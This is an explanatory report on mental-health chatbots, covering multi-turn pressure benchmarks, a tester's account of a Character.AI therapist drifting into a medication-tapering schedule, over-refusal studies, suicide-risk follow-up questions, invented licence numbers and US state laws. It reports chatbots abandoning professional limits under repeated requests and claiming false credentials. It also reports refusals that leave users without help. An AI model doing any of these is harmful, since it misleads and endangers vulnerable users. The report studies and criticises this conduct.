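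The judge in MindEth-Bench was more reliable. Two experts reviewed 100 conversations and agreed with each other on 92%. The judge matched their final verdicts 87.0% of the time. About 9% of the violations it flagged were not violations, and it missed about 11% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so they probably don't distort the totals much, but they could distort the result for a single model. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which also played the client and was one of the nine models under test. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote the patients and the criteria for a breach, played the patients and judged the replies. The researchers checked the conversations of 20 patients by hand.

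All of these rates come from simulated clients designed to provoke violations. Real users are seldom so single-minded, though someone in a panic may well ask the same thing ten times. The models are also dated. GPT-5.5, the most recent of the main ones, is no longer OpenAI's latest, and MHSafeEval included GPT-3.5, which is years old. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of what people encounter today. The finding that a good first reply doesn't guarantee a good tenth reply is more likely to hold for newer models, because they also base each reply on the conversation so far.

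A cleaner test of drift would send a model the same final request after no earlier conversation, after forty turns of harmless chat, and after forty turns of pressure. If harmless chat alone made the model more likely to give in, the length of the conversation would be the cause. If only pressure had this effect, developers could concentrate on how models respond when someone repeats a request the model has already refused.

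### A therapist character and a prescription

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) provides the clearest example of gradual change, from a test by two US consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked her antidepressant and her psychiatrist. She held a conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI.

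At the 48th message in one conversation, she wrote that maybe she should stop taking the medication. The character asked about side effects and whether she had told her doctor. About 15 messages later, it praised her longing to stop as brave. At the 68th message, she asked directly whether stopping was a good idea, and the character was cautious again, saying she should taper slowly under a doctor's guidance. But 29 messages later, it gave her its own schedule for reducing the dose. When she mentioned that her psychiatrist thought the drug was good for her, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

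A psychiatrist character resisted for longer. It warned her firmly at the 56th message and was still directing her to her own psychiatrist at around the 92nd, but by about the 150th it had begun to plan the withdrawal with her. The other three characters did not go this far.

This is one tester's account, and she was trying to find out how far the characters would go. Ellen Hengesbach, who describes the first of these conversations in STAT News' *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), writes that she doesn't claim her experience is representative. But she used no search program or unusual tricks. She mostly repeated that she felt numb and wanted to stop, as a real patient might, and much of the escalation came from the character's replies, which described the drug in darker terms than she had.

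Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the problem. Hengesbach and Winters quote an August 2025 OpenAI post saying that safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. An Anthropic researcher told TechCrunch that earlier messages increasingly influence later ones, which matches the company's ship comparison. The return of caution at the 68th message fits this account. The character could still give the warning, but after so much talk of numbness and courage, it did so only when asked directly.

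### Why training for counselling has not solved it

In MindEth-Bench, two models built for counselling, ChatCounselor and SoulChat, kept professional limits less well than most general models. ChatCounselor had the highest violation rates, and two-thirds of its first replies were already violations. SoulChat did better than one general model, Llama-3.1-8B, and worse than the other six. Both counselling models are small, so their size or age might explain these results just as well as their specialisation.

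A fairer comparison is between each specialised model and the general model it was made from. Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *PsychEthicsBench*, did this with 14 small models, using 392 principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. The models answered 2,612 open questions about ethically difficult situations, and another model judged the answers. Four of the five mental-health models gave ethical answers less often than their base models. Crispers-14B, for example, scored 64.9%, against 84.8% for its base model.

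Further training on a narrow set of data can weaken safety habits that a model learned earlier, even if the new data are harmless. Counselling dialogues may add another problem, because the model learns to speak as the therapist. SQPsychLLM-8B, which was trained only on such dialogues, often implied that it had professional credentials. A chatbot that sounds like a therapist but doesn't keep a therapist's limits is arguably worse than one that does neither, because users have more reason to trust its replies.

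Chandra and colleagues tested three small mental-health models, including ChatCounselor, and found that all three usually handled a single, direct message about suicide correctly. Searching over longer conversations, they still found 67 different ways the models could fail. In nine of these, boundaries eroded through growing intimacy, dependence or confusion about roles. In the most common kind, with 19, the chatbot kept agreeing with a user's hopelessness and never offered another way to see things.

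The 67 cases are the ones the search found, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed in 10 of them on whether there was a concern. Some of the patterns also seem too strict. Chandra and colleagues give "I'll be waiting to hear how it goes" as an example of cultivating dependence, but one such line is ordinary politeness. It becomes a problem if the chatbot never mentions anyone else the user could talk to.

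### Why flat refusal also fails

Refusing more often did not make models more ethical in PsychEthicsBench, so training a model to refuse more may not be the solution if it gives way under pressure. Llama3-8B refused most, in 37.9% of its answers, and 59.9% of its answers were ethical. Qwen2.5-14B refused less than half as often, and 84.8% of its answers were ethical. Refusing rarely did not guarantee ethical answers either, since SQPsychLLM-8B refused in about 1% of its answers and had the worst score. The benchmark used single questions without any pressure, so it tests judgement more than firmness.

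In MHSafeEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected the client in 85.9% of cases but still failed in 97.0% under the study's low threshold for failure. A reply can refuse a request and still blame or dismiss the client. Even a polite refusal can leave someone without a next step, and Shen and colleagues warn that a cold one may discourage people from seeking help at all.

A good therapist declines the part of a request that crosses a professional limit and helps with the rest. A chatbot can still give plenty of help with most of the requests in this section.

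| The user's request | What to decline | What to offer |
|---|---|---|
| "Just tell me if I'm bipolar" | Settling the question | An explanation of what doctors look for, and help with noting when the moods began and how long they last |
| "Promise me I'll be fine" | A guarantee | What usually happens, and which signs are a reason to see a doctor |
| "Should I leave him? You decide" | Making the decision | A summary of what she has said on each side, including anything that suggests she is in danger |
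| "I've stopped my tablets. Keep it secret" | A promise of secrecy, or help with hiding it | A plain account of the risks, and help with planning a call to the prescriber |
| "You're the only one I need" | Agreeing | Continued friendly conversation, and help with writing to a friend or a sister |

As in the test for stop requests, a scorer should record separately whether the chatbot still helped, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The test should also repeat the request. The man with the train to catch might ask for the promise five times, and the fifth answer should be as honest as the first, though it can be shorter: "I can't promise that. Shall we go over what you'll do if an attack starts?"

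## Danger to life and the limits of a request to stop

A chatbot should normally drop a subject when the user asks. The hardest exception is when the user may be thinking of suicide. Suppose a woman who has slept badly since her father's funeral writes to a general-purpose assistant, "Sometimes I think it would be easier not to wake up." The assistant asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" She replies, "Forget I said it. Can we just do the sleep thing?"

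If she had written "No, I'm just exhausted", the chatbot could have believed her. But she has neither confirmed nor denied it, so the chatbot must either ask once more or go back to sleep advice.

Many people discuss suicide with chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts the number who discuss suicide and self-harm at more than a million a week. Hints like hers are also easy to miss. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

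### The case for one more question

The argument for asking again is that she could die if the chatbot wrongly assumes she isn't thinking of killing herself, while an unwelcome question would only irritate her.

One objection is that a remark like hers is weak evidence. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot that overrides a request to stop after every dark remark will therefore mostly override people who would not have died by suicide.

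But it is just as hard to be sure that someone is safe. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a British inquiry which found that mental health services had rated most people who took their own lives as "low risk" at their last contact. The chatbot therefore can't dismiss her remark, though the uncertainty justifies only a small intrusion.

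The next premise is that asking about suicidal thoughts may help. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* notes that people often keep such thoughts to themselves because of the stigma, so someone has to ask. The objection is that the chatbot has already asked. According to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, some patients who have decided to attempt suicide do everything they can to hide it, and a second question is unlikely to make them disclose it. Others may learn that dark remarks lead to more questions, and stop making such remarks.

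This objection is a strong reason not to repeat the same question, but it applies less to a new one. "Are you in danger of hurting yourself tonight?" is narrower than the first question, and the answer would change the chatbot's next reply, because someone in immediate danger needs more than sleep advice.

Finally, silence may look like indifference. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that chatbots that withdraw when someone expresses suicidal thoughts may leave the person feeling dismissed or abandoned, and less willing to seek help. But she asked the chatbot not to talk about this, and it can show concern without asking a question: "OK. If those thoughts come back, you can bring them up here or call 988." The risk of seeming indifferent is therefore a reason to acknowledge what she wrote, but hardly any reason to ask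 about it again.

The argument therefore justifies asking her one more question, about immediate danger, which she is free not to answer. It doesn't justify a third question unless she gives a new sign of danger.

### How clinicians ask, and whether asking does harm

Clinicians ask about suicide directly. A doctoral student who treats clients, interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), said she checks whether a client has a plan, intent, means and access. Each "yes" raises her concern, and so does an earlier attempt. She may also ask the client to rate their intent from one to five, where one is no intention of acting and five is an attempt in progress. Many clinicians use a standard questionnaire, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, so that they describe risk in the same terms. Members of the public can learn a simpler method called QPR, for "question,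 persuade, refer".

The evidence suggests that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* cites reviews and meta-analyses in which asking did not appear to induce suicidal thoughts. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* concludes that discussion often reduces both distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said they had not found the subject distressing to talk about. Many people still fear that raising the subject does harm. In a 2015 survey, 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

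This evidence comes mainly from clinics and research studies, where people expect such questions and a human asks them. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot asks again after a refusal. McCabe and colleagues also noted that there was plenty of evidence on what to ask but little on how to ask it. The chatbot's first question to the woman was therefore probably safe, but these studies don't support asking a fifth time.

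### What a chatbot cannot do with the answer

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a therapist's duty to breach confidentiality when a patient is at imminent risk, which may mean calling the emergency services. The rules differ between places and professions. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that she tells every patient in advance that she has to take steps to keep them safe if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. She still has that responsibility when a patient refuses to answer her questions, and she can phone the next day or arrange an urgent appointment.

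These interventions can do harm too. One professional told Saltz and Leibowicz that sending police or medical staff to someone in crisis can be dangerous, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will. Another professional said that clients often feel betrayed after an intervention and threaten never to confide again, though a therapist can hope to rebuild the relationship.

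A chatbot can ask the same questions, give a helpline number, and help someone write to her sister. But it usually can't identify or locate the user, or check the next morning that she is safe. It rarely has a record of earlier attempts, which are among the best predictors of later ones. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users at risk of suicide to the police or connected them directly to human support. OpenAI had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

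ChatGPT has since gained a limited way to alert someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this person. Trained staff, who aim to review the case within an hour, then decide whether to send a short alert. The alert explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way but includes none of the chat.

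The feature won't help the woman unless she set it up beforehand. When NPR's reporters tested it in September 2026, ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user, and its voice mode at first responded that it had no such feature. OpenAI told them it was working on adding the feature to voice mode. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to nominate a contact if they believe they are a burden to others.

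A chatbot has less justification than a clinician for pressing someone who has refused further questions. A clinician may use the answers to decide whether to call an ambulance, while most chatbots can use them only to decide what to write next. Having only conversation to offer is a weak reason for a chatbot to ask more, because the most useful thing it could do with more detail is help the user make a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Clinicians draw up these plans together with the patient, and a chatbot can't do that with someone who won't take part.

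### How users experience a safeguard that misreads them

Tang and colleagues studied what it is like when a chatbot refuses or deflects in a conversation about mental health. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals, who included licensed therapists, trainees and peer support workers.

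Survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals averaged 4.07, both close to neutral. Overall, participants expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07).

Some interviewees reacted more strongly. When a man over 65 remarked that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman thinking about how to use a prayer felt insulted when ChatGPT told her it couldn't break curses. Another woman felt ashamed the first time a chatbot refused her request.

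These chatbots mistook ordinary talk for a request for medical advice or magic, not for a sign of suicide risk, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about a user whom a chatbot wrongly treats as suicidal. Such a user has more reason to feel watched, though. One interviewee worried that an unnecessary call to 988, the US crisis line, could bring the police to her door, and said the line had once checked her location. But a man who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided it had been right.

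Most of the clinicians would have asked what the person meant before refusing. One therapist, shown a case in which a user asked where to find methamphetamine, said she would ask what the person was seeking from it. She also suggested asking someone in crisis which of two helplines they would be more likely to use, because choosing reminds them that they have some control. Another professional disagreed and preferred to refer people straight to human care, because nobody can predict how a user will take a chatbot's reply.

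The study is small, and its examples came largely from news stories and online complaints, so it can't show how often refusals hurt people. But it suggests that if the chatbot asks the woman a second question, it should explain why it is asking, so that she is less likely to feel accused.

### What developers have published about crisis replies

Leading developers agree on providing crisis resources but differ on how much else the chatbot should say. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's approach for Gemini was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's approach was to acknowledge feelings and steer people towards professional care. Meta gave developers tools for blocking harmful replies, and DeepSeek had no public policy on self-harm.

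Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, Claude should stay supportive and encourage contact with other people, while a banner on the website directs the user to a helpline. The company's tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing". In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

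OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's own guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. But the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Neither Anthropic's protocol nor these OpenAI posts give a rule for a user who declines further questions. Anthropic's phrase about being overbearing comes closest, since it could cover a model that presses too hard, but it concerns offers of resources. In tests by Common Sense Media (2026), Claude kept providing crisis resources even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The organisation counts this as a strength, and it may well be one when someone is in danger, but a user whose remark was only a figure of speech would keep getting resources they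 don't need.

An independent test has a similar gap. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk and another to score the chatbots' replies. One of the five scores, "Confirms Risk", depends on whether the chatbot follows up a hint of risk with clarifying questions. If the user denies having suicidal thoughts, guiding them to human care may no longer count. A user who refuses to answer has not denied having such thoughts, and a chatbot that respected the refusal might lose marks for asking too little. The researchers told the simulated users to leave once they expected no more useful replies, and many left in apparent frustration. The test could usefully count how many of them did so right after a repeated question.

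### Four replies to the same message

The chatbot could respond in four ways to "Forget I said it. Can we just do the sleep thing?"

| Response | What the chatbot writes | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the chat | "I can't continue this conversation. Please contact a crisis service." | She loses the help she asked for and regrets having been honest |
| Repeating a hotline message | Sleep advice, with "If you are in crisis, call 988" under every reply | She stops reading the message, and the chatbot still doesn't know whether she is in danger |
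| One clear question with an offer of help | "We can go back to sleep. One question first, because it affects what would help: are you in danger of hurting yourself tonight? You don't have to answer. If you are, call or text 988 now, and I can help you work out what to say." | She finds the question intrusive, or gives a false answer |
| Continued probing | "What made you think that? Do you have a plan? Have you felt like this before?" | She closes the app, or writes whatever will end the questions |

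Ending the chat is the worst of these for someone who may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and found that they did so because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. The experts they interviewed wanted chatbots to lead people towards human contact, which is hard to do after ending the chat. One therapist told Tang and colleagues that someone who gets only a crisis number may feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

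Giving the hotline number once is sensible, but repeating it adds little. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But some replies urged the user to seek support while still helping with something dangerous, such as a farewell note, so a hotline message doesn't make the rest of a reply safe. If the number needs to stay in view, a banner outside the conversation can display it without interrupting the sleep advice.

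*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for asking a clear question about safety. The researchers gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm, with and without a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write. For posts of elevated concern, the protocol's instructions were to acknowledge the person's feelings, check directly on their safety and encourage them to seek support. The protocol reduced both refusals and risky replies. Telling the models only that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer.

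Without the protocol, the most common fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed. That also counts against a fifth option, going straight back to bedtimes as though she had written nothing worrying. Goel and colleagues tested replies to single posts and had another language model judge them, so the study supports asking directly but doesn't show how people react to a second question after refusing the first.

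Continued probing is hard to justify here. It resembles a clinical assessment, but she hasn't agreed to one, and the chatbot can't act on most of her answers.

If she answers the chatbot's one question by saying she is in danger, it should stay on the subject and urge her to contact emergency services or someone who can be with her. If she says no, or tells it again to drop the subject, it should go back to talking about sleep and ask nothing more about suicide. If she later mentions a plan or writes something that reads like a farewell, it should ask again, because the danger has changed. In all of these cases, it should still not bring up her father.

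Her request may also leave the remark in the company's records. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and reports that they made responses safer in its tests. The chatbot could reasonably be more careful because of such a note if she asks about sleeping pills next week, but the note would be a poor reason to open an ordinary conversation about sleep by asking whether she still thinks about dying.

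## Claiming to be a therapist: titles, licences and state bans

In the United States, each state decides who may practise therapy, mainly through licensing. A state can extend those rules to chatbots in three ways. It can reserve a title, such as "psychologist", for people who hold the licence. It can punish anyone who falsely claims to hold one. It can also restrict practice, barring anyone without a licence from the diagnosis and treatment it allows, whatever they call themselves.

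### What a disclaimer can cure

Suppose a company offers a character called "Dr Anna, psychologist" and puts a notice above every chat that Anna is an unlicensed AI. A false title or licence harms people by misleading them, so a notice that users read and believe can prevent that harm. But if Anna tells a user that he has bipolar disorder and should halve his tablets, the notice doesn't make the advice safer. He may follow it even though he knows that nobody qualified gave it. Licensing exists partly because patients can't easily judge treatment for themselves.

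The notice may not prevent users from being misled, even about titles and licences. If a user asks whether Anna is really licensed and the chatbot says yes, that reply contradicts the notice, and the user will probably find the answer to his own question more convincing. Some laws also forbid using the title, whether or not anyone believes it.

The practice of therapy is harder to define than a false title. Therapists work mostly by talking, and friends, priests and self-help authors can legally say many of the same things. A law that restricts practice has to specify which conversations count as therapy, and a broad definition can include comforting a friend.

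### Invented licence numbers

404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes a reporter's weeks of conversations in 2025 with therapist characters on Instagram. Users create these characters with AI Studio, a tool from Instagram's owner, Meta. The reporter had made some of them, and other people had made the rest. Asked about its credentials, one character claimed a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years' experience. It gave an invented licence number, LP94372, and offered to guide the reporter through checking it. When pressed, most of the other therapist characters also gave licence numbers or claimed to have degrees or even private practices.

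*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports a similar test by the newsroom Spotlight PA. A reporter talked to doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, writing a description to create the doctor where necessary. All five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked.

The reporters asked for credentials and had set up some of the characters themselves, so neither test shows how often a chatbot makes such claims unprompted. But people who ask about a licence are usually trying to decide whether to trust the advice, and a false number makes that check useless. A language model continuing a conversation as a psychologist will readily generate a licence number, because a psychologist would have one.

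### The complaint and Pennsylvania's suit

In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate Character.AI and Meta. The complaint went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, DC (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The coalition alleged that both companies enabled therapist characters to practise medicine without a licence. The complaint was a request for enforcement, not a lawsuit, so it could not itself compel either company to change.

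The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, filed on 1 May 2026, alleges that Character.AI engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine through a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had exchanged about 45,500 messages or other interactions with the character.

According to the petition, a state investigator told Emilie, a chatbot character, that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The character also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a licence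 number that is not valid in the state.

Character.AI declined to comment on the litigation, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a spokesperson's general defence. The spokesperson said that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a disclaimer that the character is not a real person. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that someone who has been told an interaction is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

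That argument would be stronger against a user seeking compensation. Pennsylvania wants a court order to stop the conduct, and under its Medical Practice Act it doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The disclaimers could still matter, because the petition's central charge is that Emilie talked to the public while posing as a licensed doctor. A court might decide that playing a doctor in labelled fiction isn't posing as one. The state would then have to rely more on what Emilie offered to do, such as assess a man who had described symptoms of depression.

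Character.AI also used a free-speech defence in an earlier case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-expression campaign group FIRE, reports that the judge refused to dismiss that case and was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE argues that this early ruling was wrong. If higher courts eventually agree, laws against false licence claims will probably be easier to defend than laws against offering emotional support, because false advertising has little constitutional protection.

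Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but bankruptcy generally doesn't halt a state's action to enforce its licensing laws. Two days after the filing, Pennsylvania joined other states in a notice to the bankruptcy court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states wanted any sale to address the company's outstanding regulatory problems, including chatbots that pose as doctors. They reserved their right to object but did not object in the notice.

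### The California suit over ChatGPT

Pennsylvania's case depends heavily on what a character claimed to be. A 2026 lawsuit in California concerns the advice itself and involves a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports the allegations that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems and that a crisis followed.

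OpenAI could defend such a case by arguing that ChatGPT provides health information and that users decide what to do with it. This is a good defence of a reply that lists common treatments for depression, but a weaker one of a reply that tells a particular man which drug to stop and when. The tapering schedule described earlier, which a Character.AI therapist gave a tester, would be hard to defend as information even if the character had never claimed to be qualified.

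A separate suit in California state court alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led a Florida pastor to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). It also asks a court to hold OpenAI responsible for advice, though the case isn't about therapy.

California already bans using certain terms, letters or phrases to imply that care comes from a licensed provider, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses several kinds of therapist. The relevant licensing board enforces the ban. A chatbot that gives harmful advice without using any of those terms would not break that particular rule.

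### Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

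The Illinois law also restricts what licensed professionals may do with AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and records. If they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent before using AI on it, and accepting a general terms-of-use page doesn't count. They can't let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. A therapist therefore can't give a client a chatbot to confide in between sessions, even if the therapist reads every transcript, although the client can still use ChatGPT independently.

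The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy. A chatbot can't qualify as peer support, because the Act reserves that term for people with lived experience of mental illness or recovery from substance use. The self-help exemption is more useful to app companies, and it makes the law depend partly on what a product claims to be, even though the main ban concerns what it does. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

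The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took full effect on 1 July 2025, distinguishes more clearly between claiming to provide care and providing it. One provision bars companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. Another bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

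The second provision seems not to cover a general-purpose assistant, since its maker programmed it for all kinds of tasks. It could cover a therapy app built on the same model because of the app's system prompt. The provision on claims covers statements that a company makes or "knowingly" causes its system to make. A platform could argue that it didn't know about a character like Emilie, though that would be harder to argue after a regulator or reporter had told it about the character.

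Nevada exempts administrative tools for clinicians and self-help products that don't claim to provide professional care. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000 per violation. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and those who do face discipline from their licensing boards. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work that counsellors, psychologists or social workers do with pupils.

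The state's social workers welcomed the restrictions. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from their professional association, NASW Nevada, interprets the ban as covering chatbots that pose as therapists and apps that offer diagnosis or treatment plans. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban may deny residents early access to a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial gives that objection some support. But Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, notes that a human monitored every interaction in that trial and intervened when a reply was harmful. The result is therefore weak evidence about apps without such monitoring.

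### Utah's alternative to a ban

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It applies if the company represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition, so a company can't avoid the law just by leaving out the word "therapy". It is less clear whether the law covers general-purpose assistants, which many people use to manage anxiety but whose makers don't present them as therapists.

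A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, at the start of a conversation after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. This requirement doesn't directly forbid a chatbot from claiming to hold a licence, though Utah's general licensing law may.

The company may not sell users' health information or messages, and may share them only in limited cases, such as when a contractor needs health information to keep the chatbot working. It must clearly label advertisements in the chat, and it can't use what someone types to choose which products to advertise, unless the product is the chatbot itself. For example, if a user writes that she is lonely, the company may use that message to decide whether to show her an offer for its own subscription, but not to customise how the offer looks. Utah's consumer-protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation,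 and a court can order it to give up money it made by breaking the law.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), which created these rules, also gives companies a defence against certain charges under the state's licensing law. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy with the state, kept records of how it developed the chatbot, and followed the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe how the company involves licensed therapists, handles immediate danger and lets users report harmful interactions. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

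This gives a careful developer a way to operate that Illinois doesn't offer. The comparison with human therapy is hard to make, though, because there is no single agreed way to measure the risk of either. The bill also states that filing a policy doesn't make the chatbot a licensed therapist.

### The laws of 2026 and why the counts differ

More states followed in 2026. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website, describes three new laws. Tennessee's, in force since 1 July, forbids advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. It sets a $5,000 penalty per violation and lets people sue under consumer-protection law, which the 2025 laws did not. Rhode Island's, in force since 22 June, copies the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word. In the same month, Vermont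 passed a ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional.

Moen counts six states that specifically regulate AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada and Utah from 2025, and Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont from 2026. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) leaves out Utah, which has no ban, and adds Colorado and Maine. Those two may be missing from Moen's count because it includes only laws whose text was readable on an official source. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also dates Colorado's and Maine's laws to 2026.

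Together, the lists name eight states, but the bans differ. Tennessee bans only the claim to be a therapist, while Illinois also bans the practice of therapy. Some larger counts also include laws on companion chatbots, such as Moen's count of eighteen laws in sixteen states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, include Colorado and Rhode Island among the states with companion laws, so the same state can be counted for either type of law. They also find that companion laws commonly prohibit misrepresentations about licensed services.

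Other states considered similar measures. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill by Senator Steve Padilla, who wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. Moen records that California vetoed its AI-therapy bill. In New York, a bill on professional impersonation passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the Assembly. Dechert quotes a clause under which companies could not "waive or disclaim liability" by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. This rule would remove much of the protection Character.AI seeks from its disclaimers.

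### Intrusive questions and persistence

Most of these laws were written to control who offers therapy, so they do little to regulate how a chatbot behaves in conversation.

| Law | Does it cover intrusive questions? | Does it cover persistence after a stop request? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only when they form part of therapy the Act bans | Only when it forms part of therapy the Act bans |
| Nevada | Only if the system is specifically programmed for professional care | The same |
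| Utah | It limits what companies do with the answers | Only indirectly, through an optional safety policy |
| Tennessee | No, only claims to be a mental health professional | No |
| Rhode Island | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
| Vermont | Only through its ban on unlicensed AI therapy | The same |

A woman who wants help with sleep has asked a chatbot not to discuss the hospital. In Tennessee, an app that calls itself a sleep coach could keep asking her about the hospital without breaking the state's therapy-AI law. In Illinois, an app that offered her therapy would break the law even if it never mentioned the hospital again. Repeated questions might increase the penalty, because the regulator considers the degree of harm, but the violation would be offering therapy.

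Illinois has one rule that resembles a stop request. It lets clients revoke their consent to AI being used on recordings or transcripts of their sessions. But the rule covers a tool used by a human therapist, so it doesn't protect someone talking to a chatbot alone.

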